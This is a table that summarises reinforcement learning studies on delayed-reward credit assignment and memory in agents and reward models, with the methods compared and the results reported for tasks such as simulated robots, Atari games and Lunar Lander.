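| Simulated robots and four Atari games (Ren and colleagues) | Total at the end | RRD, uniform redistribution, *RUDDER* and others | RRD generally best on robots and best in three games | Credit assignment |
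| Six simulated robots (Xiao and Jiao) | Total at the end | Gaussian model, RRD | Gaussian model better on most tasks | Credit assignment under uncertainty |
| Watch repair (Selvakumar) | Profit at the end | *RUDDER*, causal discovery | Mean of 3,327 episodes against 1,532 | Credit for one early decision |
| Delayed rewards (Wang and colleagues) | Step rewards that arrive late | Agents with and without memory | No advantage from memory | Ignoring irrelevant history |
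| Number sequences (Wang and colleagues) | Immediate step rewards | Agents with several kinds of memory | Scores fell as the task required more memory | Memory in the agent |
| Four navigation tasks (Early and colleagues) | Exact return | Memoryless network, three LSTMs | Memoryless return error 4 to 216 times that of the skip-connection LSTM | Memory in the reward model |
| The same four tasks with swapped labels (Early and colleagues) | Partly wrong return | Memoryless network, three LSTMs | Skip-connection LSTM tolerated swaps of up to about 30%, except for step rewards in Timer | Random label errors |
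| Modified Lunar Lander (Early and colleagues) | Exact return | Memoryless network, three LSTMs | Many LSTM runs stuck near an error of 2.1, which the memoryless network never passed | Training stability |
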